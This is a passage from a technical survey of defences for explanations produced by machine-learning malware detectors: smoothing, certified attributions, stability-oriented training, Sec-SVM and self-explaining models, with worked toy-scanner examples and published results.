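When the count gets too high, the service could withhold explanations but keep returning verdicts. Honest users would lose less than if their files were rejected. But an attacker could see the change and use it to find the limit. Chen and colleagues suggest waiting for a random number of queries before banning an account, which makes it harder to tell which query triggered the ban. The attacker would keep receiving real answers until the ban.

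Delaying every explanation by the same amount would reveal nothing, because the delay would not depend on the query. A threat hunter could often wait a day, but that would be too long for a tier 1 analyst deciding whether to act on an alert.

Silent false verdicts conflict with honest explanations. Suppose the toy scanner examines a signed, packed program with none of the other four traits. Its score is −0.5, so the classifier considers it harmless, but a defence like MalProtect detects a likely attack and returns "malware". The true SHAP values add up to 1.99, and adding the average score of −2.49 gives −0.5. This contradicts the verdict and reveals that something overrode the classifier. To hide this, the service would have to withhold the explanation or invent one.

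An analyst who receives an invented explanation may spend hours looking for malicious behaviour that isn't there, or block a program that the company needs. If the product gives no explanation, the analyst still has a false verdict and cannot check it. The customer would have to ask the vendor's staff, who could see both the classifier's score and the override.

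## Smoothed and certified attributions

Hiding details, adding noise and watching queries all work against outsiders who collect answers, but they do little to stop an attacker from preparing a file whose explanation misleads the analyst. Smoothing addresses that problem by making an attribution change only slightly when the input changes slightly. Some smoothing methods also certify a limit on how far the attribution can move.

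### Why an explanation can jump while the verdict stays

Many neural networks contain thousands of units that apply the function f(x) = max(0, x). As x rises from −0.01 to 0.01, the output rises only from 0 to 0.01, but the gradient jumps from 0 to 1. A gradient-based explanation would therefore give the feature no relevance at the first point and full relevance at the second.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that an attacker can make one picture's explanation resemble another's. For each of six explanation methods, they altered 100 pictures in this way, for example giving a photograph of a dog an explanation like that of a photograph of a cat. The alterations were hardly visible, the network's classifications all stayed the same, and its output typically moved by about 0.001.

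Their argument treats the inputs that share one score as a contour line on a map. The gradient always points at right angles to the contour, so someone who walks along the contour keeps the score constant while the gradient turns. How quickly it turns depends on how sharply the contour bends. In a network made of max(0, x) units, the contours are straight pieces that meet at corners, and at a corner the direction changes all at once. Dombrowski and colleagues replaced the corners with curves and proved that

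‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ| × D(p, p₀) ≤ β × C × D(p, p₀)

Here h is the gradient scaled to length 1, λ measures the sharpest bend nearby, and C depends on the network's weights. A smaller β makes the curves follow the original corners less closely and lowers the limit. D is the distance between two inputs along the contour, which can be much longer than the straight line between them, so two nearly identical files may still have very different explanations.

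The theorem covers gradients of neural networks. Gradients are useless for decision-tree models such as LightGBM, whose scores change only in steps. SHAP values for trees can also jump, because an input that crosses one split is then tested against different splits.

### Averaging, softening and testing

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. For max(0, x), this average is the probability that a noisy copy is positive. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, the averaged gradient is 0.46 at x = −0.01 and 0.54 at x = +0.01, whereas the unsmoothed gradient jumps from 0 to 1 between those points. This noise is added to the input and mostly averages out, unlike privacy noise, which stays in the published numbers.

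Dombrowski and colleagues get a similar effect without random copies. They compute the explanation on a version of the network that uses softplus, (1/β) × ln(1 + e^(βx)), instead of max(0, x). With β at about 17, the gradient again moves from 0.46 to 0.54. They prove that the two methods match for a one-layer network when the noise distribution is close to normal. In deeper networks, the explanations only look alike.

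Softplus needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, whereas SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50. When Dombrowski and colleagues attacked the smoothed explanations directly, both kinds were substantially harder to manipulate than the unsmoothed ones. The drawback of softplus is that it explains a softened version of the network that gives the verdict.

A few extreme values can distort an average, and an average doesn't show the analyst which features are uncertain. MeTFA, from *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022), replaces the average with a statistical test. It explains several noisy copies of the input and counts, for each feature, how many scores exceed a threshold. If the feature's median score were at or below the threshold, each copy's score would exceed it with a probability of at most one half. The chance of nine or more out of ten scores exceeding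 it would then be at most about 1.1%, so a count of nine is good evidence that the feature matters. The same test in reverse identifies unimportant features, and the rest remain undecided.

A second version of MeTFA calculates a confidence interval for the median and averages only the scores inside it, discarding the extremes. The test is valid for any distribution of scores and needs few copies, whereas a confidence interval around an ordinary average is reliable only with many. A scanner with 2,568 features would still need a stricter standard than agreement among nine out of ten copies, because a 1.1% error rate per feature could mislabel up to about 28 of them by chance.

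Gan and colleagues describe two security uses for MeTFA. First, it helps find where an image model relies on an object's surroundings instead of the object. It narrowed the suspect regions considerably while keeping more than 99% of their faithfulness. Second, it defends against manipulated explanations, whether the attacker changes the explanation and keeps the verdict or changes the verdict and keeps the explanation. Gan and colleagues report that it also helped against attackers who adapted to it.

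MeTFA works with any attribution method, but it multiplies the computation required. If one LIME or SHAP explanation takes 1,000 model evaluations, explaining ten noisy copies takes 10,000. The test measures uncertainty under random noise, so it doesn't limit how much a carefully chosen change can alter the explanation.

### Certificates for small numeric changes

Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, certify how many of the top K features remain in the top K after an input change. They limit the change by its Euclidean length ρ, the square root of the summed squared changes. The noisy copies of the original input and those of the changed input come from two overlapping bell curves, so averages over the two sets can't differ much. For scores between 0 and 1 and noise of width σ, feature i is certain to stay ahead of feature j if

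Φ(Φ⁻¹(sᵢ) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ sⱼ

Here s is a feature's smoothed score, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The factor of 2 appears because one feature's score may fall while the other's rises. If ρ is a quarter of σ, a feature with a score of 0.80 still ranks above every feature at 0.63 or lower.

Suppose the eighth-highest score is 0.80 and the twelfth-highest is 0.63. At least eight of the top ten features must then stay in the top ten. If three dropped out, at least one of their replacements would come from rank 13 or lower. That feature would have overtaken one of the original top eight, which the inequality rules out.

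Ordinary SmoothGrad gives no useful certificate, partly because averaging a finite number of noisy copies only estimates the true average. For an image with 150,528 values and 50 copies, Levine and colleagues calculate a possible error of 0.395 in each score. Two features would need to be 0.79 apart, on a scale from 0 to 1, before the certificate could separate them. They cut the error to 0.031 by using 8,192 copies, but the certificates were still poor. For 2,568 malware features and 50 copies, the same formula gives a possible error of 0.34.

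Levine and colleagues' solution, Sparsified SmoothGrad, sets the largest gradient values in each noisy copy to one and the rest to zero. A feature's smoothed score is then the share of copies in which its value was among the largest. This gave much larger certificates on ordinary photographs, but each explanation requires 8,192 gradient calculations. For large input changes, the certificate also guaranteed less overlap than remained when the researchers attacked the explanations.

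*Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar bound with tools from differential privacy. Adding noise to the input makes the possible explanations of two nearby inputs almost indistinguishable, much as privacy noise conceals one record, so their averages must be close too. The paper measures closeness with Rényi divergence, which tends to give tighter limits than the standard definition of differential privacy. The method combines the noisy copies' explanations by giving features more points the higher they rank in each one.

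Changing the shape of the noise lets their method cover limits other than Euclidean length, including a cap on the change to any single pixel. They tested it on photographs with 50 noisy copies and pixel values from 0 to 1. Overlap is the share of the most important pixels that stay on the list.

| Largest change to any pixel | Certified overlap | Overlap under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 67.2% | 67.4% |
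| 0.03 | 50.8% | 65.6% |
| 0.04 | 27.1% | 62.8% |

The certificate weakens quickly as the permitted change grows. The measured overlap is probably too optimistic, because Liu and colleagues designed the attack against plain gradients and then applied it to the smoothed explanation. The certified figures are also limited because the main proof covers the exact average over all possible noise. Levine and colleagues calculated how far an average of 50 noisy copies may be from that exact average. With 30 copies, Liu and colleagues' method kept 65.7% of the top pixels and Sparsified SmoothGrad kept 57.0%. With five copies, Liu and colleagues' method kept more than twice as many as Sparsified SmoothGrad.

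Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, bound the cosine similarity between the explanations before and after a change. It is 1 when two attributions have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. They draw the noise evenly from a ball around the input. The balls around the original and the changed input overlap, and the shared part contributes equally to both averages. Only the parts outside the overlap can make the explanations differ, which leads to

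cosine similarity ≥ ‖h‖ / √(‖h‖² + M² × (V_U / V_S)²)

Here h is the smoothed attribution, M is the greatest length any attribution can have, V_S is the volume of one ball, and V_U is the volume that lies in exactly one of the two balls. If half of each ball overlaps, V_U equals V_S. The certified similarity is then 0.71 if the smoothed attribution has length M, but only 0.10 if M is ten times that length. The bound therefore depends heavily on M.

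Wang and Kong also tested smoothing against attacks. With Integrated Gradients, an attribution method, smoothing raised the overlap of the top features from 47.4% to 53.0% on an ordinary model. On a model trained for stable explanations, smoothing raised it from 84.0% to 84.6%, so training helped far more than smoothing.

A single number for the whole explanation doesn't show an analyst which features to trust. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, add that a few unstable pixels can distort it, so they certify each pixel separately. Their method counts a pixel as important in a noisy copy of the image if its attribution ranks in the top K%. It certifies the pixel as important if this happens in more than a share τ of the copies, certifies unimportant pixels in the same way, and leaves the rest unlabelled.

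The certified labels hold for any change to the image with a Euclidean length below σ × Φ⁻¹(τ). A threshold τ of 90% gives a limit of 1.28σ. Raising the threshold increases the limit but leaves more pixels unlabelled. Adding more noise, which means a larger σ, also increases it but makes the model less accurate. Anani and colleagues compared 12 attribution methods on five image classifiers. LRP, which passes the score backwards through the network's layers, and RISE, which hides random parts of the picture, gave the best balance of stability, faithfulness and precision in locating objects.

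### When features are present or absent

A Euclidean limit makes sense for images, where a tiny change to every pixel is invisible. But a program either imports a Windows function or doesn't, so the smallest change to that feature is 1. Certifying an explanation against one such change, using Anani and colleagues' formula and a 90% threshold, would require noise with a standard deviation of 0.78. Noise that large pushes about a quarter of yes-or-no values past the midpoint between yes and no, so the explanation would describe programs that barely resemble the one submitted.

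What a Euclidean limit covers also depends on each feature's units. A limit of 10 covers 100 changed yes-or-no features, because √100 = 10, but only 10 extra bytes of file size. Rescaling the features fixes this mismatch, but then the vendor's choice of scale determines which attacks the certificate covers.

A limit on the number of changed features fits better. An added import counts as one change, and so does a larger file size, however many bytes the attacker adds. It is still imperfect, because one edit to a real program can change its size, entropy and byte counts together. Attackers can also add dozens of harmless features at once, so a certificate that covers only a few changes would miss many realistic attacks.

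### EnsembleSHAP

*EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) certifies explanations under this kind of limit for classifiers that use majority voting. These classifiers run an ordinary model on many random subsets of the input's features, with the other features masked, and return the majority verdict. An attacker who changes a few features affects only the subsets that contain them, so the majority often stays the same. When an attack does change the verdict, EnsembleSHAP is designed to identify the features responsible.

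The method's attribution for a feature is the share of subsets containing that feature that voted for the verdict, divided by the total number of features. To illustrate, the toy scanner votes on every set of three of its six traits and treats masked traits as absent. For the toy file, 14 of the 20 sets vote "malicious". If the attacker adds a graphical interface and version information, 14 of the 20 vote "clean".

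| Feature | Original file: share voting "malicious" | Altered file: share voting "clean" |
|---|---|---|
| Autorun key | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Packed | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Remote thread | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Unsigned | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Graphical interface | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Version information | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The two altered features rank highest in the explanation of the new verdict. In the original file, the interface and version information are absent and contribute nothing, but they still get 5 out of 10. Wang and Jia gave up the rule that an unused feature must score zero, but they proved that the scores still add up to the winning vote share, here 0.70, and rank the features in the same order as Shapley values calculated for the whole ensemble.

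EnsembleSHAP adds 0.02 to 0.03 seconds because it reuses votes that the classifier has already collected. A conventional method might test 1,000 altered inputs, each with 1,000 subsets, which takes a million evaluations of the underlying model.

If an attacker flips the verdict by changing at most T features, the certificate gives a minimum number r of those features that must be among the e highest-scoring ones. To flip the verdict, the attacker has to change the result on enough subsets of features, and each of those subsets must contain at least one changed feature. The changed features' total score for the new verdict must therefore rise by at least a known amount. An unchanged feature's score rises only when it shares a subset with a changed one, which is uncommon when the subsets are small.

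For a single changed feature, Wang and Jia's condition simplifies to

Δ × d / (2k) + s_min ≥ s_e + (k − 1) / (d − 1)

Here d is the number of features, k is the size of each subset, and Δ is the original verdict's lead in vote share. s_min is the lowest share of votes that any feature had for the new verdict before the attack, and s_e is the e-th highest. Suppose there are 100 features, each subset contains 20, and the original vote was 65% to 35%. The changed feature must appear in the top e as long as s_e exceeds s_min by no more than 0.56. If the original lead had been above 40 points, changing a single feature could not have flipped the verdict, because each feature appears in only a fifth of the subsets.

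The certified results for images come from classifiers that processed only 5% of each image at a time and combined 10,000 votes. The explanation listed the top 5% of small square patches. The table shows the average share of altered patches guaranteed to be on that list, however the attacker changes them.

| Pictures | One altered patch | Three | Five | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
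| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| ImageNette | 96% | 89% | 84% | 94% |
| ImageNet-100 | 86% | 74% | 63% | 70% |

Wang and Jia also tested text classifiers that took 1,000 votes, each with 80% of the words masked. They planted trigger words in film reviews and used each method to pick the five most important words. EnsembleSHAP found 89% of the triggers, while Shapley values found 49%. When they attacked the reviews by replacing words, removing the 10% of words that EnsembleSHAP ranked highest changed 98% of the verdicts, compared with 84.5% for Shapley values and 28% for LIME. The comparison favours EnsembleSHAP because, to save time, the researchers calculated the other explanations on the underlying model rather than on the ensemble that gave the verdict.

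EnsembleSHAP's certificate covers attackers who change the verdict and try to hide how they did it. Certificates based on smoothing mostly cover attacks that change the explanation but not the verdict. In a malware scanner, EnsembleSHAP would be most useful to a threat hunter who asks why the scanner passed a malicious file. However, the vendor can calculate the certificate only from the original input, which nobody has when an altered file arrives. The certified rates therefore describe how the method performs on test data and do not guarantee the explanation an analyst sees.

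Wang and Jia ran their experiments on text and images. Applying their method to malware would require a detector that stays accurate with most of its features masked, and a scanner with 72% accuracy would be useless. In their simulations, adding features at a fixed masking rate weakens the certificate unless the classifier takes more votes. At 10,000 votes per file, a service that scans a million files a day would need ten billion model evaluations a day. That may be practical for small decision trees but much less so for a large neural network.

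### What smoothing costs in faithfulness

An explanation that never changes is perfectly stable and tells the analyst nothing. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, therefore measure two properties. Sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation when the input moves by no more than a given distance. Infidelity measures how badly the explanation predicts the model's response to larger changes:

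infidelity = average of [ I · φ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) ]²

Here φ is the attribution and I is a random change to the input. The product I · φ is the change in score that the attribution predicts, and the term in round brackets is the actual change. Yeh and colleagues show that moderate smoothing can lower both infidelity and sensitivity.

The score f(x) = min(max(0, x), 1), which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, shows why the amount of smoothing has to be limited. The table gives the smoothed gradient at x = 0.1, how much it changes when x moves to −0.1, and the infidelity for steps of 0.5 up or down.

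| Width of the noise | Smoothed gradient | Change when the input moves | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.080 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.055 |
| 0.4 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.040 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.055 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.001 | 0.095 |

As the smoothing noise widens, the explanation becomes steadily more stable, but its infidelity falls and then rises. Moderate noise averages the slopes on either side of a corner in the score, which describes the neighbourhood better than either slope alone. Wide noise also includes distant inputs where the score is flat, so the feature looks almost irrelevant. A vendor that chose the width by stability alone would widen it past the point where infidelity is lowest.

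Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, proved that SmoothGrad trades faithfulness for stability and confirmed this in experiments with six explanation methods. They also proved that the stability of an explanation depends on the stability of the model. If small input changes barely affect a model, its explanations are stable without smoothing, which is one reason to train for stability instead. Malware authors can often change a detector's verdict by altering a few features, so stable explanations for most detectors probably require smoothing that makes them less faithful.

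### What a stable explanation still gives away

Smoothing doesn't hide which features matter. In the toy scanner, the gradient equals the six weights at every input, so averaging it over any number of noisy copies of an input returns the same six weights.

Smoothing may make it a little harder to copy a neural network from its gradients. Milli and colleagues' method looks for the sudden changes that occur when a hidden unit switches on or off, and smoothing spreads out each change. For max(0, x) with noise of width 0.1, the gradient still rises from 0.001 at x = −0.3 to 0.999 at x = +0.3, so an outsider can detect the change by comparing points that are further apart. In a large network, many of these changes would overlap, which might increase the number of queries needed. Smoothing also didn't reliably protect training records. In Ben Hmida and colleagues' tests, SmoothGrad leaked information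 about whether a record was in the training data.

A stable attribution method also reflects real changes in the score faithfully. If an attacker adds version information to the toy file, the scanner's score falls by 1.6, and the attribution should show this. An analyst who reads that the file looks benign because it has version information then has an accurate explanation of the score, even though the attacker has fooled the detector.

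## Training models whose explanations are stable

Smoothing and certificates work on the explanations of a model that is already trained. A vendor can also train the model so that its attributions barely change when the input changes slightly.

### Adding stability to the training objective

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are on the training examples. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, added a second term that grows when a small input change can shift the attribution a lot. For each training example x with label y, their method minimises

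ℓ(x, y) + λ × max ‖IG(x, x′)‖₁

Here ℓ is the loss, λ sets how much stability counts against accuracy, and the maximum runs over all altered inputs x′ within a small distance of x. IG stands for Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradient along a path between two inputs:

IGᵢ(x, x′) = (x′ᵢ − xᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂ℓ/∂xᵢ (x + t(x′ − x)) dt

The result gives each feature's contribution to the change in loss between x and x′. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute values of these contributions. Training alternates between searching for the altered input with the largest penalty and adjusting the parameters to reduce the whole expression for that input.

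The method extends adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to raise its loss. The contributions always add up to ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x). If the penalty were this plain sum and λ were 1, the objective would be the largest loss that any x′ can cause, which is what adversarial training minimises. Adversarial training therefore gives some control over attributions, but the control is weak because contributions can cancel. If an altered file raises one feature's contribution by 3 and lowers another's by 3, the loss stays the same and adversarial training does not penalise the change. A penalty that adds up the sizes of the contributions would count the change as 6. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) connects a later training method to adversarial training in a similar way.

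Chen and colleagues proved that the two objectives are the same for linear models when an attacker can shift every feature by up to ε. The worst shift pushes every feature against the correct answer, so the score moves by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. In the toy scanner, where that sum is 8.0, a shift of 0.1 in every feature moves the score by at most 0.8.

The experiments tested neural networks on pictures. The attack tried to change the explanation without changing the verdict. Each cell gives the accuracy on unaltered pictures, then the share of the most important pixels that still ranked among the most important under attack.

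| Pictures | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Attribution regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.2%, 46.6% | 98.4%, 62.6% | 98.3%, 72.5% |
| Clothing | 90.9%, 39.0% | 85.7%, 46.1% | 85.4%, 72.1% |
| Traffic signs | 98.6%, 54.2% | 97.6%, 68.9% | 95.7%, 74.0% |
| Flowers | 86.8%, 8.1% | 83.8%, 55.9% | 82.4%, 66.3% |

Adversarial training alone gave much of the gain on flowers but little on clothing. Errors on traffic signs tripled, although the drop in accuracy looks small. The penalty was also hard to minimise. On the digits it was still between 10 and 20 when training stopped, while the loss was about 1. Minimising the penalty requires second derivatives, and training became very unstable in deeper networks. The proofs cover how the objectives relate to each other, so they don't limit how far an attacker can move a trained network's explanation.

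### Cheaper ways to reduce curvature

Approximating the path in Integrated Gradients by its first step alone reduces the method to an older one that penalises large input gradients. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, compared such a penalty with other ways to reduce curvature, meaning how quickly the gradient turns as the input changes. They scaled each attribution to length 1 and searched for the small input change that turned it furthest without changing the model's output. A sensitivity of 0 means the attribution did not turn, and 2 means it reversed. The table gives their results for one ten-class image network.

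| Training | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | None |
| Penalty on input gradients | 84% | 0.11 | About four times slower |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | A second backward pass |
| Search for flat regions of the loss | 79% | 0.30 | A second backward pass |
| Smooth units from the start | 75% | 0.10 | None |
| Smooth units swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 | None |
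| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | None |

Replacing the model's units with smooth ones after training made the explanations perfectly stable but reduced the classifier to guessing. A large learning rate did nearly as well as the gradient penalty with no extra computation. The learning rate sets the size of the steps by which training adjusts the parameters, and large steps tend to lead to flat regions of the loss. Mehrpanah and colleagues proved that a larger learning rate also lowers curvature with respect to the input, but only on average and under idealised assumptions, such as that training has nearly converged. This is a reason to expect more stable explanations, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular explanation is stable.

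The gains often did not extend to explanations made from attention weights, which a transformer network uses to weigh the parts of its input. A large learning rate could even make those explanations less stable. The experiments covered only images, so a vendor with a neural malware detector would have to repeat them.

### Spreading the weight over many features

Malware authors usually change a few features completely. Changing K yes-or-no features can lower a linear model's score by at most K times its largest weight, so a vendor should keep that weight small, even if the weights' total size grows.

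Demontis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, built a malware detector on this principle. They started from Drebin, an Android detector that computes a weighted sum of yes-or-no features, such as the permissions an app requests, and explains each verdict by listing the features with the heaviest weights. Their version, Sec-SVM, minimises the usual training objective of a support vector machine, a type of linear classifier, under one extra condition:

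minimise ½ Σ wₖ² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)), with −c ≤ wₖ ≤ c for every feature k

The first sum keeps the weights small. The second adds a penalty for each app that the model misclassifies or only narrowly gets right. Here f is the score, and y is +1 for malware and −1 for harmless apps. C balances the two sums, and c is the cap. The designers may also set different caps for different features.

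The table shows how a cap of 1.2 might change the toy scanner, assuming that retraining moves every weight up or down to the cap and keeps the bias at −2.0.

| | Original | Capped |
|---|---|---|
| Autorun key | +2.0 | +1.2 |
| Packed | +1.5 | +1.2 |
| Remote thread | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Unsigned | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| Graphical interface | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| Version information | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Points added by the toy file's four traits | 5.5 | 4.8 |
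| Share of those points from the top two | 64% | 50% |
| Toy file's score | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Fewest changes that make it look clean | 2 | 3 |

Removing the autorun key and adding version information brings the toy file's score to −0.1 in the original scanner, but no two changes are enough in the capped scanner.

The capped scanner misses some malware that the original catches. For example, a malicious program that is signed and packed, sets an autorun key, starts a remote thread, and has an interface and version information scores 0.2 in the original scanner and −0.8 in the capped one. With the bias changed to −1.0, the capped scanner would catch this program, but it would also flag any program whose only listed trait is a missing signature.

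Drebin has far more features to spread the weight across. Demontis and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew the model exactly. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless apps, the standard version's detection rate fell to 60% after two feature changes, while Sec-SVM's fell that far only after 15. Without an attack, Sec-SVM detected slightly less malware than the standard version.

Counting feature changes overstates the benefit. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues altered real apps instead of lists of features. Sec-SVM required them to change more features, but the altered apps looked much the same as those that fooled the standard SVM, and every app they built evaded detection.

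### Whether even attributions predict robustness

Simulating an attack on thousands of files is slow, so it would help if the explanations themselves showed which detectors are hard to evade. Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, tested this with two measures of evenness. The simpler one is

evenness = (average size of the attributions) / (largest size)

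The measure equals 1 when every feature counts equally. For the toy file's four traits, compared with an empty file, it rises from 0.69 in the original scanner to 1 in the capped one.

Melis and colleagues trained five classifiers on two collections of Android apps, each with more than 115,000 harmless apps. They computed attributions for 1,000 malware samples and simulated an attacker who could only add features. Robustness was strongly correlated with how evenly two attribution methods, Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input, spread relevance across features. The evenness of the plain gradient was not a reliable guide to robustness, and the plain gradient also gives relevance to features that an app doesn't have. Since the study compared only five types of classifier, an even attribution is better as a quick way to choose between candidate models than as proof that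 one is robust.

Spreading relevance evenly across features also makes short lists less informative. For one sample from the FakeInstaller malware family, the ten most relevant features carried about 62% of the total relevance in a standard nonlinear classifier and about 34% in Sec-SVM, where the top four features tied. An analyst who reads a top-ten list from such a detector sees about a third of the relevance behind the verdict, and the order of the list means little.

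### Letting LIME pick the features to suppress

Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, use explanations during training to find features that the model shouldn't rely on. After ordinary training, they run LIME and flag a feature for any of three reasons: LIME gives it a high weight although a trusted reference model ignores it, the score reacts strongly to small changes in it, or its LIME weight varies a lot when the input changes slightly. Training then continues with three measures:

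1. It sets the flagged features to zero in the input.
2. It penalises the model's gradient with respect to them.
3. It adds adversarial examples to the training data.

The cycle repeats until robustness stops improving. Under the weaker of the reported attack strengths, accuracy against an attack that takes repeated small steps rose from 44.06% to 71.41% on CIFAR-10 images and from 23.06% to 41.96% on CIFAR-100. The baseline was an undefended model, and adversarial training is known to improve robustness by itself, so LIME's contribution is unclear. These figures measure whether classifications stay correct under attack, not whether explanations stay stable.

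Wang and colleagues derive a lower bound on how much an attacker must change the input, equal to the model's margin for the correct class divided by the size of its gradient. The derivation treats the model as linear near the input and leaves out the gradients of the flagged features, which training makes small but not zero. Both approximations can make the bound too high, so it doesn't guarantee that smaller changes will fail.

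For malware, the main difficulty is finding a suitable reference model. A well-trained image network can roughly locate the object in a picture, but no detector is a comparably reliable guide to which byte counts or header values should matter. After the 2019 bypass, Cylance removed its most easily manipulated features without a reference model, relying on knowledge of how attackers tamper with files.

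### Explanation drift in tree ensembles

Attribution penalties work through gradients, so they don't suit the tree ensembles that many security products use.

Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, measured how unstable the explanations of such ensembles are. They trained random forests, which average the answers of many trees, and XGBoost models, which add the trees' scores together. The four datasets covered phishing URLs, two kinds of network flow and encrypted traffic, with between 10 and 83 features. They then altered the inputs by up to 0.3 standard deviations per feature and recorded the drift, the average change in the SHAP values. Their index of explanation stability is

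ESI = 1 − average of [ D(ε) / D(ε_max) ]

D(ε) is the drift when features may change by ε, and the average is taken over the sizes tested. A value of 0.11 means that the average drift was 89% of the drift at the largest size. ZOO, the attack in the table, estimates the gradient by making small changes to the features and measuring how the score changes.

| Data | XGBoost's average accuracy under attack | Random forest, ESI | XGBoost, ESI |
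|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing URLs | 98.0% | 0.287 | 0.111 |
| Network flows (UNSW-NB15) | 88.6% | 0.142 | 0.068 |
| Internet-of-things flows (NF-ToN-IoT) | 97.3% | 0.214 | 0.159 |
| Encrypted traffic (HIKARI-2021) | 99.7% | 0.140 | 0.056 |

XGBoost's accuracy looks excellent because the attack barely works on it. The small changes the attack uses to estimate the gradient seldom cross a split, so the estimate is close to zero and the attack alters features almost at random. A random-search attack, which needs no gradient, cut XGBoost's average accuracy to between 30% and 46%. The failed attack still changed the explanations, so an analyst could receive a correct verdict with misleading reasons.

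With ten sizes of change starting at zero, the index can't fall below about 0.056 if its average uses the trapezoidal rule, as the accuracy scores do. XGBoost's value for encrypted traffic is therefore the lowest possible, which means that its explanations had moved as far at the smallest nonzero change as at the largest. The index does not measure how far they moved. Under the random-search attack on the same data, XGBoost's SHAP values moved about ten times as much as the random forest's, partly because the two models express them in different units, but XGBoost still scored better.

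Random forests were more stable than XGBoost under ZOO in 16 of 20 repeated runs across the four datasets, but in only three of the five runs on the internet-of-things flows. Rajhans and Khawarey did not require the altered inputs to be possible, so some may describe traffic that no real connection could produce. They also did not test malware.

Tree ensembles can still learn from altered examples. The researchers added altered copies equal to a quarter of the training set and retrained the models. Under the random-search attack, XGBoost's average accuracy on phishing URLs rose from 37% to 76%, while its ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points. But the random forest's accuracy under the same attack fell from 77% to 72%, probably because the changes in the added copies were too large for a model that was already fairly robust. The comparison covers only the models' verdicts, so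 it is unknown whether retraining also made their explanations more stable.

### A detector that explains itself

Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, built the explanation into the classifier. Their detector, XSEC, learns ten prototypes per class, which are typical patterns of malware or of harmless files, and a mask for each prototype that selects a few features. It classifies a file as follows:

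1. Each mask keeps its chosen features and sets the rest to zero.
2. A neural network turns each masked version into a short list of numbers.
3. XSEC measures how close each list is to its prototype.
4. A final layer turns the similarities into class probabilities.

To explain the verdict, XSEC takes the predicted class's best-matching prototypes and adds up their masks, each multiplied by its similarity. Three prototypes generally worked well. The masks don't change from file to file, so an attacker who leaves the verdict unchanged can alter only which of the class's ten masks appear and how strongly, and there are just 120 ways to choose three of them. Training also limits how quickly the neural network's output can change with its input.

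Shreekumar and colleagues attacked XSEC's explanations on phishing data with a version of the method by Dombrowski and colleagues. The verdict stayed the same in 99.55% of cases, and the cosine similarity between the explanations before and after the attack was 0.754, compared with 0.131 for LIME. LIME is a weak baseline because its random sampling makes explanations vary even for identical files. Shreekumar and colleagues also report a perfect stability score for XSEC, but this means only that the same file always gets the same explanation, and plain gradients scored just as well. They state that their results do not establish general robustness against adaptive attacks on explanations.

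The built-in explanation cost some accuracy. The table compares XSEC with an ordinary neural network on the same data.

| Task | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, XSEC | False positives, ordinary network | False positives, XSEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious PDFs | 99.85% | 98.95% | 0.10% | 0.70% |
| Phishing websites | 96.10% | 93.85% | 3.80% | 7.10% |
| Network intrusion | 99.42% | 99.15% | 0.95% | 1.10% |
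| Windows malware families | 95.72% | 94.79% | 1.09% | 1.32% |
| Network attack types | 99.92% | 99.92% | 0.03% | 0.03% |

At these rates, a scanner would wrongly flag 7,000 of every million harmless PDFs instead of 1,000. For an average SOC that already ignores most of its alerts, the extra false alarms could outweigh the benefit of more stable explanations.

### Retraining for new threats

Vendors retrain their models as malware changes, and these drawbacks would recur each time. A fourfold increase in training time may be acceptable once a year but not every day. Vendors may also need to retest the settings, because the same altered examples that helped XGBoost made the random forest worse.

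The penalties compare two inputs to one model, so they don't keep explanations stable when the model is updated. An analyst who reopens a case after an update could find different reasons for an unchanged file. XSEC learns new masks when it retrains, which could change how it groups features in every explanation.

XSEC also works best with few features. Its datasets had 38 to 135 features, and its designers recommend reducing the number before training. Cutting EMBER2024's 2,568 features to a few hundred would discard information that might be needed to detect the next malware family.

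### What an outsider still learns

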